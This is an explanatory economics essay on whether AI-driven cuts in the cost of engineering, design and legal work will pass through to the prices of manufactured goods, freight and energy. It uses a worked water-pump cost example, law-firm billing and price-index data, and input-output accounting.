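# Will AI's cheapening of engineering, design and legal work spread to manufacturing, logistics and energy?

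## The claim and what it needs to be true

*Knowledge services* are engineering, design, legal and similar work that produces information, such as a stress calculation, a set of drawings or a supply contract, whether a firm buys the work or does it in-house. The *physical sectors* are manufacturing, logistics and energy, where output depends on moving or transforming matter, such as pouring iron at a foundry or trucking the casting to a factory. AI can now do much engineering, design and legal work at low cost. Some technologists, investors and forecasters expect the savings to spread eventually to the physical sectors, making manufactured goods, freight, medicines, materials and electricity cheaper too.

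Cheaper engineering, design and legal work helps households mainly if it lowers the price of food, housing, transport and power. The saving has to pass through several steps before it reaches those prices, and some or all of it can be lost at each one.

### What Altman, RethinkX and others claim

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, set out the claim in a March 2021 essay called "Moore's Law for Everything". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and for decades computing power became cheaper as this happened. Altman expected AI to bring falling prices to housing, health care and education as well. His reason, in a passage that the critic Karpf quotes in *Let's tap the brakes on this A.I. hype-train*, was that "labor is the driving cost at many levels of the supply chain". His example is a house that robots build with solar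 power, on land the owner already has, from materials they mine and refine on the spot. The house then costs about as much as renting the robots, and if other robots made those robots, the rent is low too. In an interview with Altman, *How Machine Intelligence Will Reshape Wealth And Power*, the journalist Ezra Klein put the mechanism more bluntly, saying that AI drives the price of a lot of labour to roughly zero and everything gets cheaper as a result.

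Karpf objects that labour does not drive the cost of the things Altman picked. Housing in big cities is expensive because of zoning rules, short-term rentals and rich investors, and American university fees kept rising while professors' pay did not. Altman's house example assumes that the owner already has the land and finds the raw materials on it. It shows what happens to a price when labour is nearly the whole cost, but not how many products are like that.

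The 2021 essay also predicted that knowledge work would become cheap before manual work. Within five years programs would read legal documents and give medical advice, within ten they would do assembly-line work, and in later decades they would do almost everything, including scientific discovery. Fortune (2026) reported that by March 2026 Altman was describing founders in India who wanted to build companies with no staff, using AI to write the software and handle the legal work. Altman also expects AI to lower prices across the economy. According to Futurism's *Big Spenders*, the argument is that one person with $1,000 of computing could soon finish software that used to occupy a team. But that example is about software, which is information, rather than physical goods such as pumps or cement.

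Altman wrote more about physical production in his later essays. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he predicted that intelligence and energy would both become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. People would build the first million humanoid robots by conventional means, and those robots would then mine and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to produce more robots, chip plants and data centres. As the production of data centres became automatic, the cost of intelligence would fall towards the cost of electricity. Altman was more guarded in *Three Observations* (2025). He wrote that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and he expected the prices of many goods to fall dramatically in the end, but he allowed that land and luxury goods may become much more expensive and that some industries will change very little. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026),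 Altman and Pachocki made accelerating the economy one of OpenAI's three main goals, but rejected automating everything as unfulfilling and dangerous.

RethinkX, a research group that forecasts technological disruption, sets out the supply-chain argument in more detail in *Why will all products and services get cheaper, not just some?* (2026). It argues that the price of a good consists of layers of human work: extracting the raw material, processing it, manufacturing, transporting, stocking and selling. Machines, buildings and energy contain labour too, because people designed, built and maintain them. Cheaper labour therefore reduces the cost at every layer. These savings compound because cheaper labour makes robots, energy, raw materials and transport cheaper, which lowers the cost of labour and production again.

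RethinkX uses the *Baumol effect* to explain why earlier automation had narrower effects. Sectors whose productivity grows slowly become relatively more expensive and take a growing share of spending, which slows overall growth. The title of *Why AC is cheap but AC repair is a luxury*, from the venture capital firm a16z, gives an everyday example. Suppose an assembler once made one air conditioner a day, and a repairer on the same wage did four repairs a day. A repair then cost a quarter as much in wages as a new unit. If the assembler now makes four units a day, while the repairer still does four repairs and both still earn the same wage, a repair costs as much in wages as a new unit. RethinkX expects robots and AI to end this by doing the repairer's work. It lists exceptions: prime land, rare materials, status goods and things people value because a human made them. Regulation, taxes and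 market power can also keep prices up after costs have fallen.

Elon Musk makes the strongest version of the claim. He expects AI and robots to produce so much by 2036 that money becomes irrelevant and deflation becomes the main economic problem, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*. The investor Vinod Khosla replied that this would happen "only if the politics permits this great abundance."

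### Three routes from cheap services to a cheaper pump

These statements conflate three ways AI could make a physical product cheaper. The example below uses an industrial water pump to show the differences, with invented figures to keep the arithmetic simple.

| What the maker pays for | Cost per pump |
|---|---|
| Iron and steel castings | $4,000 |
| Motor, bearings and seals | $2,400 |
| Factory wages | $1,600 |
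| Plant, tools and energy | $1,000 |
| Engineering, design and legal work | $600 |
| Freight | $400 |
| Total | $10,000 |

**Lower input bills.** An input's *cost share* is the fraction of a product's total cost that goes to it. Knowledge services make up 6 percent of this pump's cost, so halving their cost makes the pump $300, or 3 percent, cheaper to make. The customer may not get all of that saving. *Pass-through* is the share of a fall in a seller's costs that reaches buyers as a lower price. If the maker takes $200 off the price, pass-through is two-thirds. If the maker buys its drawings from an outside firm, the saving has to pass from the design firm to the maker and then from the maker to the customer. With two-thirds pass-through at each step, the customer gets about $133 of the $300.

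The maker's suppliers also use knowledge services, such as mould designs for the foundry and contracts for the trucking company. Economists trace these purchases with an *input-output table*, a national account of what every industry buys from every other industry. If the table shows that foundries spend 5 cents of each dollar of sales on engineering and legal work, the $4,000 of castings includes another $200 of that work.

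**Better designs and discoveries.** Cheap engineering also changes what the maker builds. An engineer who once had time to compare five shapes of impeller, the spinning part that drives the water, can now compare thousands. If one of them allows a smaller casing and cuts the metal by 10 percent, the castings cost $400 less, which is more than the maker would save by halving its engineering and legal bill. The pump's owner may save even more in running costs. A pump that draws 20 kilowatts for 6,000 hours a year uses 120,000 kilowatt-hours, which cost $12,000 at 10 cents each. That is more than the pump cost to make, and a design that needs 5 percent less power would save $600 a year.

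A good design can thus save far more than the design work costs, and the 6 percent share does not limit the gain. Economists would measure this gain as a rise in *total factor productivity* (TFP), which is output per unit of all inputs combined. If a factory makes 105 pumps with the same people, machines, metal and power that used to make 100, its TFP has risen by 5 percent. New alloys and drugs also belong on this route, as does Altman's hope in *The Gentle Singularity* of doing a decade's research in a year.

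**Machines that replace manual work.** Altman's house and RethinkX's layers of labour depend mostly on robots. In *Near-zero cost labor*, Seba, Dorr and Libby calculate the hourly cost of robot labour by dividing a robot's lifetime cost by its hours of useful work. They estimate that an early humanoid robot would cost $40,000 to $200,000 over its life and work for about 20,000 hours, which gives $2 to $10 an hour. RethinkX's *How much will robots cost in the future?* (2026) describes a later robot with a lifetime cost of $10,000 that works 22 hours a day for five years. That is about 40,000 hours at 25 cents each, before electricity and maintenance. RethinkX's *15 Insights into Humanoid Robotics* forecasts a cost of less than $1 an hour before 2035 and less than 10 cents before 2045.

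The value of a robot's hourly rate depends on how much the robot gets done in an hour, so RethinkX prefers to count tasks per hour per dollar. If the pump takes 50 hours of factory work at $32 an hour, the labor costs $1,600, as in the table. A robot at $10 an hour that works as fast as a person does the same work for $500. At half the speed, it costs $1,000, and at less than about a third of the speed, the person is cheaper. RethinkX concedes that early robots are less reliable and don't last as long, and that software, downtime and fitting the robot into a factory all add to the cost.

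The connection with engineering, design and legal work is less direct on this route. AI software guides the robot, and cheaper engineering reduces the cost of designing and installing it, but someone must still build the robot, and it must handle metal reliably. The possible savings are much wider, because the prices of castings and freight include the wages of miners, foundry workers and drivers. Robots that build robots could also, in principle, enlarge the whole industry.

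### The six conditions

Whether a pump, a medicine or a kilowatt-hour becomes cheaper depends on six conditions, though not every route to a lower price needs all six. Each condition may hold at one firm for years before it holds across an industry. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology's use and effects across firms and industries. For example, one pump maker might adopt an AI design tool this year and its competitors might follow over the next ten. The market price may hardly move until enough of them have done so.

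1. Buyers pay less for the services. AI may halve an engineering firm's costs while its fees stay where they were. This matters most for the route through lower bills. A pump maker with its own engineers gets the saving directly, though its customers may not.

2. The services are a large share of cost, or they are what delays output. At 6 percent of the pump, they are a small share. Building projects can carry more. *Soft costs* are a project's costs other than equipment, materials and installation labour. For a new pumping station they include the site design, the permit, the contracts and the interest on the loan, but not the pump, the concrete or the fitters' wages. Delay can matter more than the fee. If the station stands finished for three months while the owner waits for a permit, quicker paperwork delivers water sooner, whatever the lawyers charge.

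3. The inputs that stay expensive can be replaced or made cheaper. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how readily buyers or producers replace one input or good with another when relative prices change. It is high where a maker can easily switch from a steel casing to a plastic one. Between drawings and metal it is close to zero, because a maker with ten times as many drawings still needs a casing. Below 1, the two are complements. An input with no good replacement can become a *weak link*, a necessary task that limits total output however well the other tasks go: a factory with 100 motors and 60 seals ships 60 pumps. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* makes the general point that if machines can produce most things very cheaply, scarcity does not end but moves to something else.

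4. New designs can be tested, approved and built. The better impeller is only a file until a foundry has cast it, engineers have run it on a test rig and the maker has retooled its line. A new drug has to go through clinical trials. The design route depends on this condition above all.

5. Machines can do manual work for less than people. The fair comparison is the full cost of each finished task, breakdowns and installation included. The robot route fails without it, while the pump maker can still collect the $300 from cheaper paperwork.

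6. AI's own demand for power and equipment does not cancel the saving. Altman described the pressure at an investors' meeting in March 2026. In Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, OpenAI's aim is to make intelligence "too cheap to meter", but Altman also named turbines, transformers and memory-chip plants as bottlenecks, all of which need skilled tradespeople to build. If computing capacity falls short, Altman added, OpenAI either cannot sell enough or "the price gets really high". Data centres also compete with factories for electricity, copper and electrical equipment. For the pump maker, a rise of 12.5 percent in the price of motors, bearings and seals would add $300 to each pump, exactly what it saved by halving its engineering and legal bill.

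## Whether engineering, design and legal work has become cheaper to buy

AI can separately change how long a legal or engineering task takes, what it costs the provider, and what the client pays.

### Time, cost and price

Suppose a law firm spends 10 hours on a supply contract for the pump maker. Each hour costs the firm $200 in salary, office space and insurance, and the firm bills $400. An AI tool then cuts the work to 6 hours and adds $100 for software. The time falls by 40 percent and the firm's cost by 35 percent, from $2,000 to $1,300. The change in price depends on how the firm charges.

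| How the firm charges | Price to the client | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI: 10 hours at $400 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| With AI: 6 hours at $400 | $2,400 | $1,100 |
| With AI: 6 hours at $550 | $3,300 | $2,000 |
| With AI: fixed fee of $4,000 | $4,000 | $2,700 |

At the old hourly rate, the client saves $1,600 but the firm saves only $700. Pass-through is well over 100 percent and the firm's profit nearly halves, so the firm has a strong reason to raise its rate, switch to fixed fees or find more work to do on the contract. At $550 an hour, it makes the same profit as before and the client still pays $700 less. A higher hourly rate therefore does not prove that legal work has become more expensive. The firm's $700 saving is also uncertain, because it pays its lawyers salaries and saves money from the four spare hours only if it fills them with other work or employs fewer lawyers.

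Many estimates of the time saved come from early tools. Filippucci, Gal and Schief tabulated seven studies of tools from 2020 to 2023 in the *Supplemental Appendix to "Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI"* to choose an assumption for a growth model. The average gain was 37 percent, or 31 percent without the programming studies. The other tasks were customer service, business consulting and everyday writing, and none of the studies covered engineering drawings or legal drafting. The average also mixes reductions in time per task with increases in output per hour. Someone who needs 40 percent less time for each task completes 1/(1 − 0.4) = 1.67 times as many tasks in an hour, a 67 percent gain in output. When all the results are converted to output per hour, the average gain is 57 percent.

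The 2026 figures for lawyers are their own estimates, which are weaker evidence than a timed trial. Above the Law reported a survey in which 14 percent of respondents said they saved 6 to 10 hours a week, or 15 to 25 percent of a 40-hour week. The share who saw no benefit fell from 16 percent to 6 percent in a year. The outlet calculated that a lawyer who charges $300 an hour and loses 6 to 10 billable hours a week would bill $86,000 to $144,000 less a year.

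Engineering and design firms appear only as part of a much wider group in the national accounts. Highfill and Samuels (2026), of the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), found in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* that productivity grew faster in 2022 and 2023 in the industries that used the most AI. Those industries include software publishers and estate agents as well as professional and technical services, the official category for engineers, architects and lawyers. The result was weaker when they sorted industries by their AI use in 2018 instead of 2022.

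### What law firms charge

In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (2026), Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish what lawyers produce, such as motions and contracts, from what clients want, such as a settled dispute or a closed deal. They argue that three bottlenecks can keep the results from becoming cheap even if AI makes the documents cheap.

**Practice rules.** US states forbid people without a law licence to apply the law to someone's particular case, and most restrict who may share in a law firm's fees. LegalZoom, a company that automates legal forms, has faced lawsuits over such rules in several states since 2011. New providers can appear quickly where states relax the rules. Arizona dropped its ownership limits, and its number of authorised providers rose from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. Utah tightened its entry requirements over the same period, and its number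 fell from 39 to 11. These rules mainly hurt households and small businesses, since a pump maker that already has licensed lawyers can let them use whatever tools they like.

The outcome of a lawsuit depends partly on whose lawyers do better, so if AI makes each motion cheaper, both sides may file more of them and neither may be better off. Curl and colleagues give the example of the switch from paper to digital documents, which should have made it cheaper to search an opponent's files but led lawyers to request more documents and overwhelm each other with them. Among Fortune 200 companies, the average yearly cost of large lawsuits rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Merger agreements grew from 35 pages in 1996 to 88 in 2016.

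This history is only suggestive. Curl and colleagues concede that evidence on the cost of document exchange is limited, and they cite the legal scholar John Coates, who argues that longer merger agreements address real new risks. They also accept that contract work is less adversarial than a lawsuit. A pump maker and its foundry, for example, both gain from a clear delivery schedule. Neighbours who oppose a power line are more like opponents in a lawsuit, because they gain from every objection they can file cheaply.

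**Human involvement.** Judges have to decide cases, and managers have to understand what they sign. An AI system might draft 50 good clauses in a moment, but someone at the pump maker must still work out what those clauses commit the company to. Curl and colleagues cite a rough prediction by the law professor Yonathan Arbel that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. If court capacity does not grow to match, disputes will take longer.

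Big US law firms' accounts for the first half of 2026 show no fall in what clients pay overall. *Biglaw Is Riding The AI Boom To A Record First Half* (Rubino, 2026) reports a survey by the bank Wells Fargo of the Am Law 200, the largest US firms by revenue, which found that revenue rose 12.4 percent and net income 17.5 percent. Standard hourly rates rose by more than 10 percent, which Law360's *Firm Revenue Climbs 12.4% In First Half Of 2026* (2026) called record gains. The rates that firms actually collected rose 7.3 percent, compared with 9 percent a year earlier. Discounts accounted for some of the difference between standard and collected rates, but most of it came from work that firms had not yet billed or clients had not yet paid for. That backlog grew 17.7 percent, and Wells Fargo noted that clients were checking invoices more closely and taking longer to pay.

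Official figures also show prices rising. The producer price index for business and commercial legal services, which tracks what sellers receive, rose 9 percent in four months, from 191.7 in December 2025 to 208.9 in April 2026 (U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Producer Price Index by Industry*, 2026). The largest monthly increase came in January, when many firms reset their rates. By comparison, final-demand producer prices as a whole rose 4.7 percent in the 12 months to July (U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Producer Price Indexes*, 2026).

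Hourly rates alone could mislead, as the example of the $550 lawyer shows, but hours also rose. The law firms in Wells Fargo's data logged 4.5 percent more hours in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to ABA Journal's *Surge in BigLaw's first-quarter revenues, new Wells Fargo data shows* (2026). The Thomson Reuters Institute's *Law Firm Financial Index Q1 2026* (2026), which uses different data, put growth in demand at 2.7 percent, about three times the long-run average.

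Curl and colleagues would expect this if AI led both sides to do more work. A boom in deals would also produce it, and Wells Fargo credits much of the activity to spending on AI itself, such as contracts for data centres. If there are twice as many deals and each takes a third less time, total hours still rise. The surveys do not include the price of a comparable contract or lawsuit, so they are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

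Law firms, rather than their clients, seem to have kept most of whatever AI has saved. Profits grew faster than revenue even though costs were rising, with overhead at the firms in the Thomson Reuters index up 8.3 percent in the first quarter. By the second quarter, according to the Thomson Reuters Institute's *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026), technology was among the fastest-growing overheads and profit per head was still growing faster than revenue. Curl and colleagues offer a reason why competition does not stop this. Clients often cannot judge legal work even after it is done, so they pay for a firm's reputation, and a cheaper rival finds it hard to prove that it is as good.

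Some legal work has become cheaper. Associates, the salaried lawyers below partner, charged an average of $390 an hour at firms ranked 151 to 200 by revenue, down from $434, according to ComplexDiscovery's *One Benchmark, Three Directions*. The figures come from invoices held by Wolters Kluwer, which sells software for controlling legal spending. Smaller firms may also be passing savings on to clients unintentionally, because a firm that still bills by the hour and needs fewer hours sends a smaller bill. Law360 Canada's *Small Law AI Use Isn't Translating Into Revenue, Report Says* describes a 2026 survey by the legal software company Clio, in which 86 percent of solo lawyers and 78 percent of small firms had not changed their pricing because of AI, while more than half of the largest firms had. Smaller bills would help to explain why more than 70 percent of solo and small firms used AI but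 only about a third linked it to higher revenue, according to the North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026). Nearly 60 percent of the largest firms linked AI to higher revenue, according to Clio's *Small Law Firms Lag Larger Peers on Using AI to Grow Revenue*.

Some of the biggest clients now want law firms to share their savings from AI. Adam Meshel, Citigroup's global head of legal, told the Financial Times that if AI had reduced the hours on a matter, the bank expected "costs to come down significantly per transaction" (excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *And it begins…(a good start…)*, 2026). Citigroup has started to make firms bid for work and explain how much AI is saving them. Morgan Stanley plans to put most of its outside legal work through competitive bids and arrangements such as fixed fees by the end of 2026, according to HRD's *AI is threatening to disrupt this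 profession's pay*.

Bidding could lower legal fees where complaints about hourly rates have not, because rival firms must quote for the whole job and a firm that needs fewer hours can quote less. But a bank that buys legal work for hundreds of similar transactions can compare quotes far more easily than a pump maker that needs two supply contracts a year. Some clients also still accept higher rates. The Texas Lawbook reported that Texas law firms raised theirs by 10.3 percent in the first half of 2026 with little resistance.

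### Doing the work in-house

A company can avoid the argument over fees by having its own staff do the work. *Law firms' billing model faces disruption as clients turn to AI* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reports that in a survey of 100 UK law firms by the bank HSBC, 60 percent named clients taking work in-house as a cause of disruption. David Beech, who runs the law firm Knights, said clients' own lawyers might even be using AI tools that their outside firms had recommended.

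The best reply to the evidence on billing rates is that a company can save money by having its own lawyer use AI, without a discount from anyone. Suppose the pump maker's lawyer costs $150 an hour and needs 8 hours with AI for the supply contract, two more than the specialist. The contract then costs $1,200 instead of $4,000. Practice rules allow this because the company's lawyer is licensed. But the foundry's lawyer has the same tools, and a manager still has to read the result. Curl and colleagues expect in-house lawyers to spend less time drafting and more time judging how an agreement affects the business.

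Savings of this kind do not show up in fee data, which cover only the work that companies send out. They may also raise the average hourly rate, because if clients keep the routine contracts and send out only the hard cases, outside firms will bill a larger share of their hours at senior rates. So far the large US firms have not lost hours overall, which limits how much work clients can have taken in-house on balance. Amateur use of AI can also add to legal bills. Helen Drayton, another UK law firm chief executive, told Harris-Davison that some clients arrive with AI-generated strategies, which the lawyer must then spend time advising against.

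### Engineering and design fees

Engineering prices have risen much more slowly than legal prices. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Commodity* (2026) put engineering services at 147.4 in September 2026, up about 2.4 percent from the 144.0 listed for a year earlier in the bureau's broader series. Producer prices as a whole rose roughly twice as fast, so engineering became slightly cheaper in relative terms.

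The more specialised indices cover only a few months each. According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, prices for engineering of industrial and manufacturing plants, the kind a factory owner buys, fell 0.6 percent between December 2025 and March 2026, while prices for architectural services rose 0.4 percent between September 2025 and January 2026. These changes are far smaller than the halving of cost in the pump example, and could reflect AI, weak demand or ordinary fluctuation. As with law, an index that follows hourly rates would not show a fall in the hours each drawing takes.

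How designers charge affects how soon a client sees any saving. In an invented example, a designer charges 8 percent of the construction cost of a $10 million pumping station, or $800,000. If AI halves the designer's hours, the fee stays at $800,000 until someone renegotiates the percentage. If the designer uses the spare time to find a layout that is 10 percent cheaper to build, the client saves $1 million on construction, but the fee falls to $720,000. A percentage fee therefore keeps the price of design up and discourages the cheaper designs that would save the client the most.

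Under a fixed fee, the designer keeps the whole saving on the current job, so has a reason to work faster. The client benefits at the next tender if competitors have the same tools and bid the price down. Under hourly billing, the client pays for fewer hours immediately, but the designer has the same temptation as lawyers to raise the hourly rate.

For most public works and buildings in the United States, a licensed engineer or architect must also sign and seal the drawings, and is responsible for errors in them. Suppose a set of drawings takes 100 hours, 60 for drafting and 40 for checking and approval. If AI removes 80 percent of the drafting time, the total falls to 52 hours. If the engineer then spends 10 extra hours checking unfamiliar AI output, the total is 62 hours, a saving of 38 percent on the whole job. Faster drafting also does not reduce the cost of liability insurance.

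Designing the pump differs from designing the pumping station because many US states exempt engineers from licensing when they design products for the manufacturer that employs them. Manufacturers should see the saving soonest in products they design in-house, since they have no outside fee to renegotiate and often no seal to obtain, although they are still liable for a faulty pump.

### Whether industries that use AI charge less

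Another way to look for pass-through is to compare whole industries. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, did this for 61 private US industries. They start from an accounting identity for each industry:

*growth in output price = sum of (cost share × growth in price) over all inputs − growth in TFP*

If labour is 30 percent of an industry's costs and wages rise 4 percent, that adds 1.2 points to its price growth. If total factor productivity rises 1 percent, prices can rise by 1 point less. Highfill and Samuels ranked sectors by the share of firms that reported using AI and called the top quarter AI-intensive. They compared how price growth changed after 2021 in AI-intensive sectors and the rest.

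| Average growth in output prices per year | 1998–2021 | 2022–2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-intensive industries | 1.2% | 2.3% | +1.1 points |
| Other industries | 2.2% | 5.6% | +3.4 points |

The two changes differ by 2.3 points a year, with a standard error of 0.6, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Highfill and Samuels suggest that lower prices like these could pass along supply chains to final buyers, but they say they have not shown that AI caused the lower prices.

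There are good reasons to doubt that it did. Price growth in the AI-intensive industries sped up, and the gap appeared because it sped up more elsewhere. Only about 5 percent of US firms reported using AI in 2022, and ChatGPT came out in November of that year. The AI-intensive group consists of 11 industries in information, real estate, professional services, company management and education, none of which makes goods. Almost anything that raised the price of goods in 2022 and 2023 would therefore have made this group's price growth look slow by comparison.

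Commodity prices are the obvious possible explanation for the gap, because energy and many materials became much more expensive in 2022. The AI-intensive industries spend about 4 percent of their revenue on materials and 1 percent on energy, compared with 24 percent and 3 percent for other industries. Yet in the study's breakdown, materials account for only 0.2 points of the 2.3-point gap, and energy for none. Higher commodity prices could have had a larger effect through profits. The comparison group includes oil, metal and farm producers, whose windfall profits would appear as a higher return on capital, and every industry counts equally regardless of size. Capital and materials together added 1.3 points to the comparison group's acceleration. If commodity shocks caused all of that, which is a generous assumption, they would account for more than half of the gap.

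Wages could explain some of the rest. Labour accounts for 1.1 points of the gap, and most of that comes from workers without a degree. Their wages make up 6 percent of costs in the AI-intensive industries and 16 percent elsewhere. A shortage of warehouse staff, cooks and builders after the pandemic would produce the same pattern without AI.

The productivity figures are the evidence most favourable to AI. Calculated from the study's own accounting identity, TFP growth rose by about 1.2 percentage points in the AI-intensive industries after 2021 and fell by about 0.9 points in the others, so part of the difference again comes from a bad period for the comparison group. The productivity result is also not independent of the price result, because statisticians calculate an industry's real output by dividing its sales by a price index. If the index understates a rise in consultants' fees, it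 overstates their productivity by the same amount.

Salem Abo-Zaid, an economist at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, reached the opposite conclusion in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation* (2026). Abo-Zaid built a quarterly index of US AI activity from patents, investment, the use of AI-related capital and data-centre construction, and estimated how inflation moved with it. By this estimate, AI added an average of about 0.2 percentage points to annual inflation between 2007 and 2025. The figure is close to 1 point using only AI-related capital, and indistinguishable from zero using only patents. After late 2022, producer-price inflation was also 0.75 to 1 point higher in industries whose workers do more of the tasks AI can perform.

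Abo-Zaid argues that AI lowers some costs but raises others, such as computing and power, while the building boom adds to demand and better pricing software helps firms charge more. The nationwide estimate has the same weakness as the BEA study. AI investment surged in the same few years as post-pandemic inflation, so a statistical association cannot fully separate the two.

The industry results conflict less than they seem to. Highfill and Samuels grouped industries by whether firms used AI, while Abo-Zaid grouped them by whether AI could do their workers' tasks, and industries where it could may not have adopted much AI. The BEA figures include all of 2022, when goods prices were surging, and stop in 2023. Abo-Zaid looked at the time after late 2022, when goods inflation had eased and service prices were still climbing. This swing in goods prices could make office-based industries look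 cheap in one study and expensive in the other, even if AI had little to do with either result.

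## How much cheaper services can take off the price of a physical product

Price data for 2022 and 2023 are too noisy to show whether AI has made anything cheaper. Simple accounting can still show the most that cheaper engineering, design and legal work could take off the price of a pump or a car.

### The price-accounting rule

The percentage change in a product's price equals the sum of the percentage changes in its input prices, each weighted by its cost share, minus the growth in TFP. Highfill and Samuels applied this identity to whole industries, but it also works for a single product. Knowledge services make up 6 percent of the pump's cost, so halving their price contributes 6 percent × −50 percent, or −3 percent, to the change in the pump's price, which is the $300 reduction from the earlier example.

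The saving can appear in different parts of the formula. If the maker buys its drawings from an outside firm, the price of an input falls. If its own engineers do the work in half the time, their salaries stay the same but each pump takes fewer hours of their work, so the maker's TFP rises by about 3 percent. If the maker then keeps $100 of the $300 as profit, that $100 appears as a higher return on capital, which adds 1 percent back to the price.

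*Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, explains why the cost share is the right weight. If a maker uses a quantity *x* of an input at price *p*, and the product costs *C* in total, the input's share is *px/C*. A 1 percent rise in *p* raises *C* by *px/C* of 1 percent. Using slightly less of the input would save almost nothing, because the maker had already chosen the cheapest mix. The paper's example is gallium, a metal that makes up so little of a chip's cost that even a large price rise barely matters, although a chip maker cannot make the chip without it.

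### Savings along the supply chain

The maker's suppliers also pay engineers and lawyers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that knowledge services are 8 percent of every manufacturer's costs and that their price halves. Each manufacturer saves 4 percent directly. Suppose also that half of its costs are parts and materials from other manufacturers that save just as much. Those inputs become 4 percent cheaper, which takes another 2 percent off its costs. The suppliers' own suppliers contribute 1 percent, the tier behind them 0.5 percent, and so on:

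*4% + 2% + 1% + 0.5% + … = 0.04 / (1 − 0.5) = 8%*

The maker's own knowledge work accounts for 8 percent of the product's price, and the knowledge work in its parts and materials accounts for another 8 percent. Even if all this work became free, the price would fall by only 16 percent, because the other 84 percent pays for factory wages, machines, energy and other costs.

Real industries have different shares, so economists do the same sum with an input-output table. Let *A* be a table in which each row lists what one industry spends on every other industry's products per dollar of its own costs, and let *s* list each industry's direct saving. The total savings *t* then satisfy *t = s + At*, which gives:

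*t = (I − A)⁻¹ s*

*I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1, and *(I − A)⁻¹* is the *Leontief inverse*, which adds up all the tiers at once. The pump's foundry spends 5 percent of its sales on knowledge services, so halving the price of those services takes $100 off the $4,000 of castings. If the makers of motors, bearings and seals save 4 percent, their $2,400 of parts become $96 cheaper. These two savings raise the total saving from $300 to $496, or about 5 percent of the pump's cost.

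This calculation assumes that every firm passes on its whole saving. If each firm in the 8 percent example passes on only two-thirds, the customer's saving falls by half, to 4 percent:

*(2/3 × 0.04) / (1 − 2/3 × 0.5) = 4%*

Incomplete pass-through therefore reduces the saving more in long supply chains than in short ones. The saving also takes longer to arrive in long chains, because each tier has its own contracts to renegotiate. Standard tables, however, understate the saving because they treat a new machine tool as an investment rather than a purchased input, so *A* excludes the engineering in the factory's equipment.

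Dueñas and Mandel (2026), in *Structural economic change under the digital transformation*, simulated how productivity gains spread among 163 industries in 49 countries and regions. They raised productivity only in digital industries, such as computing and telecommunications, and let firms adjust their prices and suppliers gradually. Prices fell and output rose well beyond the digital industries. Sales rose more than GDP, and in some industries value added, which is sales minus purchased inputs, fell. The simulation supports the claim that savings pass along supply chains, but it assumes the initial productivity gain and does not cover law or engineering separately.

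### Hulten's theorem

The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 how to add up productivity gains across an economy. A small gain in one industry raises the economy's total factor productivity (TFP) by the gain multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of GDP, which economists call its *Domar weight*.

In an economy where pumps are the only final product, foundries might sell $50 million of castings to pump makers, who sell $100 million of pumps to the public. GDP is $100 million, because the price of the pumps already includes the castings. Each industry's weight is its sales divided by GDP, which is 0.5 for the foundries and 1 for the pump makers. If both become 1 percent more productive, the economy's output rises 1.5 percent. Savings build up along the supply chain because the pump makers get cheaper castings and also use them more efficiently, which is why the weights add up to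 more than 1.

*Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks (2025)* applies the theorem to a technology that accounts for a fifth of all spending. If that technology becomes 10 percent less productive, total output falls by 2 percent. The theorem assumes an efficient economy, in which prices match costs. Where firms have a lot of market power, sales are a less reliable guide to how much a productivity gain would raise total output.

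A small industry can still matter if its gains are large and last long enough. BEA (2026) calculated that computers and electronics produced over a quarter of US TFP growth between 1997 and 2024, while accounting for only about 1.5 percent of the economy's value added. The industry contributed 0.169 percentage points a year, which, relative to its value added, implies productivity growth of about 11 percent a year, enough to double productivity every six or seven years. Halving the cost of engineering work would be equivalent to only one such doubling. To match the gains from computers, AI would have to keep lowering that cost, and firms would have to keep finding uses for more engineering work.

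Knowledge services have no such record. Over the same 27 years, legal services subtracted 0.014 percentage points a year from US TFP growth, while the much broader category that includes engineering and design added 0.022. Part of the reason may be that statisticians struggle to measure how much a law firm produces.

### How much of a product's cost is knowledge work

No official table shows exactly what manufacturers spend on engineers, designers and lawyers. Spending on research and development (R&D) is the closest widely available figure for in-house engineering. The table uses 2022 data from *Domestic net sales, R&D, and R&D-to-sales ratio*, a survey table from the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). The last column shows the direct saving if all of this R&D cost half as much.

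| Industry | R&D as a share of US sales | Direct saving |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors and other electronic components | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Medicines | 16.9% | 8.5% |
| Aerospace | 9.9% | 5.0% |
| Machinery | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| Cars and car parts | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Chemicals other than medicines | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Cheaper services could save the most on products that require the most research. NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion* puts the 2023 ratio of R&D to sales at 25.8 percent for semiconductors and 17.8 percent for medicines, but only 5.5 percent for manufacturers as a whole. Bulk materials have much lower ratios, at 0.7 percent for basic chemicals and 0.3 percent for petroleum and coal products in 2022, according to NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for by the company and performed by the company*. Cheaper engineering alone will therefore do very little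 to lower the price of petrol or chlorine.

Cheaper services can also lower the cost of chips by lowering the cost of the equipment used to make them, which standard input-output tables miss. Makers of semiconductor machinery spent 17.9 percent of their sales on R&D in 2021, according to NCSES's survey table for that year. If such machines account for a fifth of a chip's cost, a figure assumed here for illustration, halving the cost of that R&D would take about another 1.8 percent off the cost of the chip.

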